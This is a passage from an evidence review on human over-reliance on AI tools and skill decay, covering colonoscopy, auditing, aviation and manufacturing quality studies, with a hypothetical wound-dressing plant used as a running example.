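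The number of diagnostic colonoscopies at the centres also rose, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see people from their waiting lists. The doctors may not have been much busier overall, because they had lost their screening work, but the patients from the waiting lists may have had adenomas more or less often than the earlier patients.

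It is also unclear whether the doctors searched for less time or searched just as long and noticed less. They do most of their searching while they withdraw the camera, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long that took.

The examinations with the AI switched on complicate matters further:

| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
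| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Even with the tool's help, the doctors found adenomas slightly less often than before they had any AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier randomised trial had found that this tool raised the detection rate by about a fifth. If it did the same in Poland, the doctors' 25.3% rate with the tool would have been about 21% without it (25.3 divided by 1.2), close to the 22.4% they actually achieved without it. A change in the patients could therefore explain all three rates without any loss of skill, but the rates fit equally well if the doctors became worse and the AI made up for part of the loss.

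Companies can overestimate a tool's benefit if they test it only by comparing their staff's performance on days with and without it. In the table, detection after the AI arrived was 2.9 points higher with it than without it, but detection with the AI was still 3.1 points lower than before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group were already used to having help.

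The fall was also uneven. The five women doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, the later unaided examinations would have produced about 40 more detections, about 26 of them by the women. Centres that started with high rates also fell furthest. Regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good few months to be followed by more ordinary ones, probably explains some of this. It can explain why the best performers fell most, but it is a weaker explanation for a fall at every centre.

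### Lost skill or less effort

Even if the AI did cause the fall, skill decay would be a doubtful explanation. The doctors still did nearly half of the later examinations (648 of 1,382) without AI, and it seems unlikely that someone with decades of experience would forget how to spot an adenoma in three months while getting that much unaided practice.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. This resembles automation complacency, except that it continues when the automation is off. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when an AI was helping, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If the same thing happened in Poland, the doctors needed to search more actively, and a course on recognising adenomas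 would have helped them little.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. A doctor might scan each image less closely but take more care to expose the whole lining of the bowel. On this view, the change is harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is missing or wrong.

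A reviewer at the dressing plant might likewise stop cross-checking dates because the software does it, and spend the time talking to operators on the sealing line. Her reviews might well improve until the software missed a date that mattered, such as 4 March. But the Polish data include no measure of whether the doctors got better at anything else, so reallocation is no better established than deskilling. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for studies to determine whether the effect is real.

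### No decline over three years in Japan

A longer study found no such fall. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. Okumura and colleagues then matched similar patients from each, which left 2,356 examinations with AI and the same number without. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors carried out these examinations.

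Okumura and colleagues grouped the doctors by whether their detection rates before the AI arrived were above or below 25%. They tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that moves up or down when someone does consistently better or worse than a target. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started above 25% continued to improve, while those who had started below it showed no significant change.

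*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial published with the study, treats the result as reassuring. It suggests that doctors who were good at detection may have learned from the AI and applied what they learned when working without it. They may also have improved through three more years of practice. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it cannot separate the two explanations. The editorial also acknowledges that developers of the AI system were on the research team and that the study covered only one centre and included no beginners.

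The editorial's explanation for the difference between the two studies is less convincing, because it describes the Polish decline as concentrated among less experienced doctors when all 19 were highly experienced. The length of the studies may matter more. If the Polish doctors simply searched less hard in their first months with the tool, a three-year study could have averaged out a temporary dip. The Polish decline may also have been unrelated to AI.

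Neither study covers people who always work with AI. The Polish doctors worked without it on many days, and the Japanese doctors presumably worked in rooms both with and without it. If regular unaided work preserves skill, both groups had plenty of it. A reviewer who finds an AI draft in every file does no unaided work, so even the good result from Japan is weak evidence that this reviewer would stay skilled.

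A much larger American project could help to settle the question. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes how the health system for US veterans randomly chose where to deploy AI devices between October 2022 and February 2023. The researchers compared 42 facilities that received them with 97 that did not. The published results measure detection with AI available, not unaided skill. If the 42 facilities switched off their devices for a few weeks, researchers could use the random assignment to compare the unaided performance of doctors who had used AI for years with that of doctors who had not.

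The evidence on doctors is still limited. *Augmentation or erosion?* appraised nine studies, and only the Polish one measured whether people retained their skill. The review concludes that nobody has established how large or lasting such effects are. It did not appraise the Japanese study. *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, also finds little empirical evidence so far that AI will cause widespread deskilling.

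### Accountants who lost their software

Skill loss through disuse is more plausible when people have let a system do the work for years. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a case published in 2018 by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team. A group of accountants had relied for more than a decade on non-AI software that automated their work on fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When they lost access to the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

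This was a single case, and no one had tested the accountants before they started using the software. Some of them may have joined during that decade and never learned to do the tasks by hand. But ten years of continuous use is a much better test of how disuse affects skill than three months of using a tool only on some days.

Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite later work on the subject by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, from 2023, for the idea that automating mental tasks encourages complacency and weakens people's expertise and their awareness of what they are doing. These effects can reinforce each other. An accountant who relies on the software has less reason to follow how it reaches a figure, and once she stops following, she is less able to recognise a wrong one. She then sees few errors, so she trusts the software even more. She also has little reason to notice that her own skill is fading,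 because the finished accounts still look right.

The same could happen at the dressing plant without any visible sign, because the reviewers would still close records on time. Nobody would have a reason to doubt them until the software was down for a week. In Lenharo's article, Rinta-Kahila sensibly advises people to be aware of how much they hand over to AI and to question its output, but people caught in this cycle are the least likely to notice that they need this advice.

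### Audit software that leaves little choice

Financial auditors have for years used support systems that guide them through an audit. Some of these systems are restrictive, meaning that they leave the auditor little choice about how to do the work. Seethamraju and Hecimovic describe a 2014 study by Dowling and Leech in which junior auditors felt that a restrictive system had made them better auditors because it made their tasks so easy. Seethamraju and Hecimovic call this an illusion of competence, because the auditors mistook learning to operate the system for learning to make audit decisions.

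They also summarise research by Seow (2011), in which novices who had to explore on their own found more weaknesses in a company's controls than novices who relied on a system. People who had to use a restrictive system tended to leave things out. Both results suggest that people may come to look only where their software directs them, though neither proves that anyone lost knowledge they once had.

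Software for corrective actions can be just as restrictive. Suppose the plant's system made investigators choose a cause from a menu that listed operator, machine and method but not a change of supplier. An investigator who had closed two hundred cases with that menu might be quick and confident but never think to ask for the goods-in log.

### Hand skills and thinking skills in pilots

Pilots, like Bainbridge's control-room operators, need both manual and cognitive skills when they work without automation. The cognitive skills include tracking the aircraft's position, planning what to do next and working out what a failed instrument means. Gan and Gan report that in simulator research by Casner and colleagues (2014), airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation had retained their manual control better than their cognitive skills.

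This agrees with a broader review of skill retention by Arthur and colleagues (1998), which Gan and Gan also cite. It found that people lose unused skills faster when the task is mental or demands accuracy than when it is physical. These findings suggest that diagnostic skill needs more protection than manual skill.

Practice matters even for the more durable kind of skill. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a hand-flown precision approach, in which the pilot follows guidance signals down towards the runway. Gan and Gan report that recent flight practice predicted performance more strongly than total flight experience or time since flight school. A simulator study by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also linked manual handling to recent flying.

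Nobody assigned these pilots to fly more or less, so those with more recent practice may have differed in other ways. The study by Haslbeck and Hoermann also doesn't establish how quickly diagnostic skill fades, because it measured flying by hand. Still, it gives reason for caution about treating long experience as proof of present ability. Some regulators already require pilots and reactor operators to have practised recently.

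Judging a corrective action is almost entirely a thinking skill. Its closest equivalent to manual control is probably the job's routine, such as knowing which form to open, how to set out an Ishikawa diagram and whom to ask for a signature. If reviewers follow the same pattern as pilots, they will retain this routine longer than the ability to see why a date in a log matters. A manager watching them work would then mostly see the routine they had retained.

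### Skills that never form

The clearest experiment on AI and skill concerns people learning something new. In 2026, Shen and Tamkin, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, randomly divided 52 software engineers into two groups and gave them a basic coding task. According to Lenharo, everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on what they had learned.

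The group with the assistant scored an average of 50%, and the group without it scored 67%. The gap was especially wide on questions about diagnosing errors in code. Reviewers of corrective actions need much the same ability, because they must find what is wrong with something that looks finished.

Because participants were randomly assigned to use the assistant or not, this experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy studies. Lenharo presents it as a test of whether software engineers are losing skills, but it measured how well they learned a new one. Participants had to learn to use a programming library, a collection of ready-made code, and had never been able to diagnose those errors before. The experiment also covered only one task, so it cannot establish whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of ordinary work.

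Gan and Gan note that the results also differed with how people used the assistant, so the 17-point gap is an average that will not apply to every user. Seethamraju and Hecimovic report that, in research on older decision aids, Arnold and colleagues (2023) found less risk of deskilling among novices when a system offered explanations automatically or displayed expert knowledge visually, and when the form of the explanation suited what the user already knew.

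At the plant, a tool designed this way might show a new reviewer a chart of the leak rate over time, with deliveries and staff changes marked on it, before proposing a cause. The reviewer would see how an investigator connects a jump in leaks with an event. The proposed cause could still be wrong, and an explanation that teaches well can also persuade someone to accept a wrong cause.

Experience may also affect how much people gain from the tool. AAMC describes a Danish study in which AI raised the detection rate of experienced colonoscopists by more than 12%, while inexperienced ones did not improve significantly. The AI was on during these examinations, so the results do not measure unaided skill, but they suggest that giving beginners a good tool is a poor substitute for teaching them.

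### New and experienced auditors

Two reviewers at the dressing plant might both approve retraining the operators, though one investigated leaks for ten years before the software arrived and the other joined last spring and has only seen AI drafts.

At first, the experienced reviewer is more likely to stop paying attention than to lose knowledge. Three months with the software should not make her forget what she learned in ten years of investigations, and if she has stopped looking at the goods-in log, she could start again immediately. After ten years of approving drafts, she might be in the same position as the accountants. Nobody knows how long this change takes, and a quality manager can't work out a rate for her from the studies of doctors and pilots.

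The newcomer may have trouble from the first case. If he learns as the software engineers did, he learns less from each investigation the AI completes for him than he would have by doing it himself. He might also feel quite capable, as the junior auditors with the restrictive system did.

Companies can create this problem while trying to avoid it, by letting AI handle only the simple cases and leaving the hard ones to people. Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite research by Samiolo and colleagues (2023), who found that auditors' ability to use AI for higher-value tasks depends on their experience of the low-value ones. New investigators learn to ask what changed and when by working on simple cases, such as a cracked label or a late delivery. If the software takes all of those cases, a newcomer's first investigation may be a hard one, such as a leaking dressing.

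An auditor can also be experienced in one field and new to another. Mitchell and colleagues point out that experts rely too much on AI especially when a task lies slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced programmer uses it to write in an unfamiliar language. If a certifier sends an auditor with twenty years in packaging to a plant that fills sterile injections, she may be no better than a beginner at judging whether the AI's explanation for particles in a vial makes sense. Her years of service would be a poor guide to which proposals she can judge alone.

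If the plant can set aside only a few cases for people to investigate without AI, most should probably go to the newcomer, who has more to gain from each one. The evidence that AI interferes with learning also comes from a randomised experiment, whereas the evidence that it erodes established skill is mixed. But the experienced reviewer is the person who can catch a bad proposal today, so the plant should also use some cases to check that she still does.

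## Incidents, interviews and surveys from quality and audit work

The experiments on wrong advice and the studies of skill over time took place mostly in hospitals, cockpits and accounting firms. Evidence from quality work consists largely of inspection findings, executives' explanations and surveys. This evidence comes from situations closer to the one at the dressing plant, but nobody controlled for other factors, and the people explaining a failure often had a stake in how it looked.

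### A drug maker that didn't know what the law required

In October 2025, FDA inspectors spent three days at Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, which made homeopathic drugs, including products sold for shingles and genital herpes. The firm told them that it had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. The inspectors also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. The firm replied that it had not known validation was legally required because the AI agent's output had not mentioned it.

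In *Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, the FDA objected that Purolea had failed to review AI-drafted documents for accuracy and compliance, as the law requires of a drug maker's quality unit. The agency did not object to using AI to draft them. Purolea has since stopped production. If it starts again and uses AI for work under the manufacturing rules, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations". The condition applies only to Purolea, but it rests on rules that bind other drug makers too, and its wording is broad enough to cover a proposed corrective action.

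Review alone might not have prevented the validation failure. A reviewer could have found every AI-written procedure accurate and still not noticed that none covered validation. They would have needed to know already what the procedures should cover. The retraining draft at the dressing plant has a similar gap. The past cases it cites are real, but it doesn't mention the new film.

An authorised reviewer may also lack the necessary knowledge. Purolea could have authorised the same person who had relied on the AI. Elsewhere in the letter, the FDA advised the firm to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation and evaluate its corrective and preventive actions, which would bring in the missing knowledge.

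Purolea may have lacked competence before it relied on AI, so its case doesn't show that relying on AI caused a loss. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes an interview with Kalie Richardson, a lawyer, who concluded from the FDA's letter that "no one knows enough to know what AI is telling you is wrong." Establishing a loss would require evidence that the firm had once done the work properly, such as validation reports from before it used AI, and the FDA mentions none. The AI may have made the lack of competence harder to see by giving the firm documents like those of a company that knew the rules.

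The firm's other violations also suggest a more basic problem than its use of AI. Inspectors found insects, filth and leaves in the facility, and a loading door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outdoors. Purolea released products without testing them for microbes, and its quality unit failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. It also accepted suppliers' certificates of analysis without establishing that their tests were reliable. Purolea trusted paperwork from people much as it trusted paperwork from AI, so its over-reliance may have been the firm's habit rather than an effect of the software.

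The case shows that a manufacturer can put AI-written procedures into use with no one able to judge them, but not how often this happens. Warning letters report serious violations, and firms that review their AI drafts carefully leave no comparable public record.

### Ford's experienced engineers

Ford had many competent engineers, but some left. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* that recalls were costing the company $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. In June 2026, executives told reporters that Ford had hired 350 veteran engineers over the previous three years to help fix its quality problems.

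The executives put much of the blame on how Ford had used automation. In Transport Topics' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra says the company had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, head of vehicle hardware engineering, says Ford mistakenly thought that introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would produce a high-quality product. According to TechSpot, the executives also said that much of what departing engineers knew was never written down, so it was missing from the AI's training data.

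A company can lose its ability to judge AI proposals through retirements and redundancies, even if each remaining reviewer is as good as ever. This is different from skill decay, and in these reports nobody at Ford claimed that the engineers who stayed had become worse at finding faults or had checked the software less carefully. Refresher courses would not restore the knowledge that departing employees took with them, unless someone who still had it taught the courses.

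It is a little too simple to say that Ford replaced people with AI and then had to rehire them. Transport Topics describes many of the 350 specialists as former employees and others as coming from suppliers. But Ford later told Motor1, in a statement quoted in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, that it had added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", so some of them had presumably never left. The statement begins with a 2023 reorganisation that put engineering, manufacturing, suppliers and quality under one leader.

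Ford also kept its AI tools. The veterans reprogrammed some of them, and Rogelberg describes a camera system that checks hose and electrical connections at 33 plants and alerts the operator when it finds a fault. The veterans also run mandatory weekly design reviews and train younger staff. If junior engineers take an active part in those reviews, they get regular practice at looking for faults before anyone knows whether there are any.

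Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in the 2026 JD Power survey of new cars. JD Power (2026) found that quality had improved across the industry, but a general improvement would not move one brand up nine places, so something at Ford probably changed. The reorganisation, the new specialists and the reprogrammed tools all arrived within a few years, so there is no way to tell how much each contributed. The survey covers only the first three months of ownership, and Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in America. Galhotra expects recalls to fall as newer vehicles replace older ones, but would not say when.

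### Records that blame "human error"

Ford's tools lacked knowledge that engineers had never written down. An archive of closed CAPA investigations can have the opposite problem, because many of its written explanations may be wrong. The quality professionals Mayer-Negm interviewed said that investigators often rush to meet the deadline for closing a case and investigate less thoroughly as a result. That pressure would help explain why "human error" is such a common finding, since it is quick to write, doesn't require a trial on the production line, and has a ready-made remedy in retraining.

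Mayer-Negm asks whether language models would improve this process or "just automate bad habits". She could not answer this from her interviews. As at the dressing plant, a tool that draws on past conclusions can repeat their mistakes, and a company could easily fail to notice. Suppose an archive holds 100 leak investigations. Operators caused 20 of the leaks, but hurried investigators blamed them for 60, including those 20. A tool that reproduced every conclusion in the archive would be wrong about at least 40 leaks, yet it would score 100% if the company tested it against the same archive.

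The tool that underrated a packaging site's deviations for Bhandari's client repeated old patterns in much the same way. A general-purpose language model has learned from far more than one company's files, so it might suggest a change of supplier as the cause if someone asked it for other explanations. The danger seems greatest when a tool relies mainly on the closest past cases, but none of these sources compares the two kinds of tool on records with known errors.

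Mayer-Negm recommends that companies audit their deviation and CAPA data and standardise their documentation before they introduce a model. Standard wording would make the 60 operator-error cases easier to find but not more accurate. Marking the cases in which the same failure came back after the corrective action would probably help more, because recurrence suggests that the recorded cause was wrong or incomplete. The absence of recurrence is weaker evidence that the recorded cause was right, since leaks can also stop for reasons unrelated to the corrective action.

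Her interviewees had a more interesting use for language models as devil's advocates, proposing explanations that staff might avoid for political reasons. At the dressing plant, for example, a reviewer might avoid blaming the cheaper film because the manager who chose it might also be the reviewer's boss. Using a language model doesn't fully remove that pressure, because whoever writes its instructions still has a career to protect.

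The interviews show how people inside the industry explain poor investigations, but they can't establish what share of investigations are poor. Mayer-Negm, a head of quality operations at a drug company, chose six people who had experience of CAPA and had already encountered AI or other digital tools. They may describe the problem accurately and still be unusual in how much it bothers them.

### Audit firms that counted users

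A company could measure whether its AI tools make its reviewers better or worse. The largest British audit firms were not doing so when the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors of company accounts, asked them in 2024.

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) covers the six largest firms: BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. The regulator requested information and supporting evidence in April 2024, met each firm, inspected policies and looked at a small sample of tools, which included long-established data analytics as well as AI. All six firms had processes for testing tools before release, for example by comparing a tool's output with the output they expected. After release, the firms mostly counted how many audit teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage licences. The FRC found "no formal monitoring" to quantify how the tools affected audit quality.

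One firm reported tool usage against targets, which a team could help meet by running the tool on every audit and accepting whatever it produced. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on its approval form. The others told the FRC they would cover limitations in training or guidance where relevant.

The FRC's findings are better evidence than a survey because it checked documents instead of relying only on what the firms told it. But they describe only six firms, as they were more than two years ago, and the firms' failure to measure harm doesn't show that harm occurred. If the firms had measured their tools' effects, they might have found that the tools improved audits.

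According to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), some firms have begun to use generative AI to perform audit procedures and write documentation, although inspectors saw limited use of it on audits in the past year. The FRC plans to review how the largest firms control and monitor it. Some firms also now give more weight to curiosity when hiring, which they consider more important where staff might rely too much on automated output. This seems sensible, but the FRC offers no evidence that people hired this way catch more errors.

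People under investigation by the Financial Reporting Council must be able to identify, explain and justify their use of AI, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's summary, *Financial Reporting Council Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026). An auditor could meet that requirement with good notes on why the tool was suitable and still have been unable to spot its mistake.

Enforcement cases are a poor guide to whether AI has made auditors less careful. Auditors in these cases often lacked professional scepticism or failed to challenge managers' assumptions. But the cases that ended in settlement in the year to March 2026 had lasted an average of 50 months, so many of the audits must date from before ChatGPT, when auditors were already accepting weak explanations from people. If inspectors find the same faults in an AI-assisted audit, they will need to compare it with other audits before they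 can blame the AI.

### What quality and audit surveys ask

Surveys reach more people than inspections, but most ask what an organisation uses or what its staff worry about. ISACA, a professional association, polled people in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology for its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). Ninety per cent believed employees in their organisation used AI, and 22% said the return on it had met or exceeded their expectations. In a preview of the results, ISACA (2026) also said human oversight of AI decisions appeared limited. These are respondents' impressions of their organisations, and IT auditors were only one of the groups surveyed.

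Estimates of how many companies use AI depend on a survey's wording and sample. In Octave's manufacturing survey, 47% of respondents used AI, and 51% of those had generative AI, according to Metrology News. That is about 24% of all respondents. The survey covered managers and directors at companies with at least 1,000 employees, so it would have excluded a small plant making dressings. The research firm Censuswide surveyed 752 quality leaders and project managers for the 2025 edition, according to Quality Magazine, so part of the apparent rise in AI use since then may come from asking different kinds of people.

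In ZenQMS's life-sciences survey, 60% of respondents were using AI for quality management or open to using it. About half of all respondents were open to it but not yet using it, which leaves only around one in ten as users. That is far below Octave's figure, but the two surveys covered different industries.

Some published figures are hard to interpret without knowing what respondents were asked. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Manufacturing Industry to Experience Surge in AI Adoption* refers to a skills shortage "impacting 85% of product quality outcomes". This may mean that 85% of respondents thought the shortage had affected quality, which would be a very different claim from one about 85% of outcomes.

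Surveys that ask about over-reliance measure concern about it rather than how often it occurs. *NSC, Wolters Kluwer Enablon Report Finds Adoption of AI Growing Rapidly*, in Ethical Marketing News, reports that 65% of 1,053 American professionals polled in workplace safety, operations and risk management named over-reliance as a key risk of AI. Respondents can fear over-reliance without having seen it, and those who rely too much on a tool may not notice and so have nothing to report.

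### Confidence in AI and critical thinking

A more detailed survey, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), asked 319 people about particular tasks they had done with AI. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft led the study and recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. All the participants used generative AI at work at least once a week, and 72% were under 35. They came from many occupations, with computing and mathematics the largest group at 18.5%.

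Participants described up to three real tasks each, which gave 936 usable examples. For each one, they answered yes or no to whether they had thought critically, after seeing examples of what that might involve, such as verifying the accuracy of code. They said yes for 555 of the examples, or 59%. They also rated their confidence from 1 ("not at all confident") to 5 ("extremely confident"). The table converts the study's regression results into odds:

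| Question | Odds of reporting critical thinking, for each extra point |
|---|---|
| "How confident are you in the ability of GenAI to do this task?" | Multiplied by 0.50 |
| "How confident are you in your ability to do this task without GenAI?" | Multiplied by 1.30 |
| How confident they were in evaluating the AI's output for the task | Multiplied by 1.36 |

If one person has a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking, an otherwise similar person whose confidence in the AI is one point higher would have a chance of about 43%. General trust in AI made no significant difference once the model included confidence in the AI at the particular task. If the same is true of reviewers, a quality manager would learn little by asking them whether they trust AI in general, and more by asking how confident they are that it can find the cause of a leak.

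The survey can't establish that confidence in AI made people think less. Checking may instead have changed their confidence. Some may have checked the tool's work many times, found it reliable and reasonably stopped, while others may have found mistakes and lost confidence. The result is consistent with automation complacency, but it isn't evidence of skill decay because Lee and colleagues did not test anyone's ability without AI. They also did not assess whether the finished work was correct.

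The answer also depends on what people noticed about their own thinking. A reviewer who skimmed the retraining draft and found it sensible might sincerely answer yes, while an expert who saw at once that the dates did not fit might answer no because spotting the problem took so little effort.

Participants also compared how much effort mental activities took with and without AI. Analysis, which included identifying causes and finding evidence, took less effort with AI in 72% of the examples where it applied. Evaluation, which included judging quality against criteria, took less effort in 55% and more in 16%. Less effort may mean that the AI helped people think, or that they thought less.

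The written answers are more directly useful because they give reasons for not checking. Eighty-three of the 319 participants mentioned trust in the AI or reliance on it, 55 thought the task was trivial, and 44 lacked time. One sales representative had a daily quota to meet and used AI to save time. Another 58 found the AI's answers difficult to inspect, for instance because they did not know enough about the subject. Warning all of these people about over-reliance would not help those who lacked time or knowledge.

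Eleven participants said that critical thinking was not part of their job. One of them wrote marketing copy with ChatGPT and left the verification to another part of the team. This can work well if the other people know that they are responsible for checking. At the dressing plant, the investigator might leave the checking to the reviewer, while the reviewer assumes that the investigator has already looked at the goods-in log.

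## Evidence on training, practice and feedback

The easiest way to try to reduce over-reliance is to tell reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. Researchers have tested such warnings since the 1990s, with weak and inconsistent results. Letting people experience a mistake during training works better, but mainly against the kind of mistake they experienced.

### Telling people that the tool can fail

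In *Automation*, a 1998 report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft. A monitoring aid told them when to respond to events, but it gave six wrong instructions and missed six other events. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right.

One group of students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and a second group learned that they must. A third group also learned how people come to rely too much on such aids and how to avoid it. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for the group told they must check and 3.84 for the group told they could. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference. None of the training reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid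 gave no prompt.

Explaining the problem helped, but even the best group followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions when the correct reading was in view. A procedure that only requires reviewers to verify every AI proposal resembles the "must" condition, which did not do significantly better than the "could" condition.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, a study from the University of Deusto in Spain, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings about AI and whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after it is switched off. Participants with no medical expertise classified invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about ten, which all had the same mix of colours. They then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

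In one experiment with 198 people, a general warning that AI systems are not infallible roughly halved errors on the samples the AI got wrong. A repeat with 243 people was less encouraging. It included a group that never had the AI's advice:

| Group | Errors on those samples, AI on | Errors afterwards, AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Warned | 32% | 15% |
| Not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

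The warning made no detectable difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that it protected people afterwards, because the unwarned group still differed significantly from people who had never used the AI and the warned group no longer did. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups, 15% against 24%, was not significant, so the evidence for this protection is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

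More than 80% of participants who used the AI in the repeat said they had noticed errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. However, a reviewer who knows how often a tool is wrong does not necessarily know which proposals are wrong.

The errors that persisted after the AI was switched off matter for any plan to keep reviewers in practice. A reviewer at the dressing plant who has read a year of AI drafts blaming operators might keep blaming them when she investigates without the software. That is a guess based on a 13-minute task, but it is a reason to give reviewers feedback on their unaided work as well as the chance to do it.

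### Letting people experience a failure

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a simulated spacecraft to compare warnings with experience. Participants supervised its life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. To check a diagnosis, they had to click on tank levels, flow rates or graphs, so the researchers could measure what share of the relevant readings each person opened before accepting the diagnosis.

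Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this set-up with 24 participants. They told everyone that the aid might fail, but only half encountered wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. People who accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that experiencing wrong diagnoses did not make people check the system more when the aid was silent.

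Their own experiment, also from 2008, tested the opposite case. Its 23 usable participants were engineering students who had practised finding faults by hand. During training, the aid failed to raise the alarm for two of ten faults in one group and worked perfectly in the other. Both groups had been warned to cross-check it. In the main session, the aid worked for nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms.

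When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the groups did about equally well, because by then the warned group had also experienced a failure. Experiencing missed alarms had taught participants to watch for more of them, but when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault, 74% of all participants accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups.

A training set for corrective actions therefore needs several kinds of flaw. If every bad draft contained an invented reference, reviewers would learn to check references and would pass the retraining draft, whose references were all real. The set should include drafts with a wrong cause, drafts with a correct cause but a remedy that does not remove it, and drafts with an effectiveness check too small to detect failure. For a customer such as the hospital group, it should also include an incomplete 8D report that the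 screening tool has passed.

*Misuse of automation* reports a larger experiment that Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran in 2010 with 88 engineering students. All had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand and been warned always to cross-check the diagnostic aid. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students with no earlier failure accepted this wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had experienced one (5%).

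The early failure also had a lasting effect on checking. Among students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had experienced the failure opened 97% of the relevant readings, against 92% for the others. They kept checking even though their trust in the aid recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses. This partly answers Bainbridge's worry that deliberate failures would make operators stop trusting the computer. However, two hours is a short time, and Reichenbach and colleagues did not report whether these students also rejected more correct diagnoses.

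More checking would not have prevented every error, because five of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen, and the other knew that the readings contradicted the aid but accepted its diagnosis anyway. A software log showing that a reviewer opened the goods-in record is therefore weak evidence that she took in the date. Asking her to write down what the record implies about the proposed cause would be a better check.

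These results fit reasonably well with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Experiencing failures reduced the bias in Berlin, and explaining the bias to Skitka's students helped, but neither eliminated it.

Training in the subject may also help. *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, a study of 210 people judging wounds with AI advice, found that those who diagnosed better, or had certified training in wound care, agreed less often with the AI's wrong recommendations. The study did not assign the training at random, so people who chose to take it may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a company should teach reviewers about seals and films as well as about AI.

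### Making people answerable for the right thing

In another of Skitka's experiments, participants who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring missed more events that the aid failed to report and followed more of its wrong instructions. This was a correlation among 39 people, so it does not show that the feeling caused the errors.

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that the effect of accountability on automation bias depended on what people were accountable for. People showed less bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

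Quality departments often hold reviewers accountable for things like closing records on time. A reviewer's signature makes her formally responsible for the decision, but if nobody asks her to explain it, she may feel answerable mainly for the deadline. A manager could pick a few approvals each quarter and ask the reviewer what evidence ruled out the other causes. This suggestion applies a laboratory result to a different job, and it would work badly if reviewers learned to write defensive notes instead of investigating.

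### Why results teach reviewers so little

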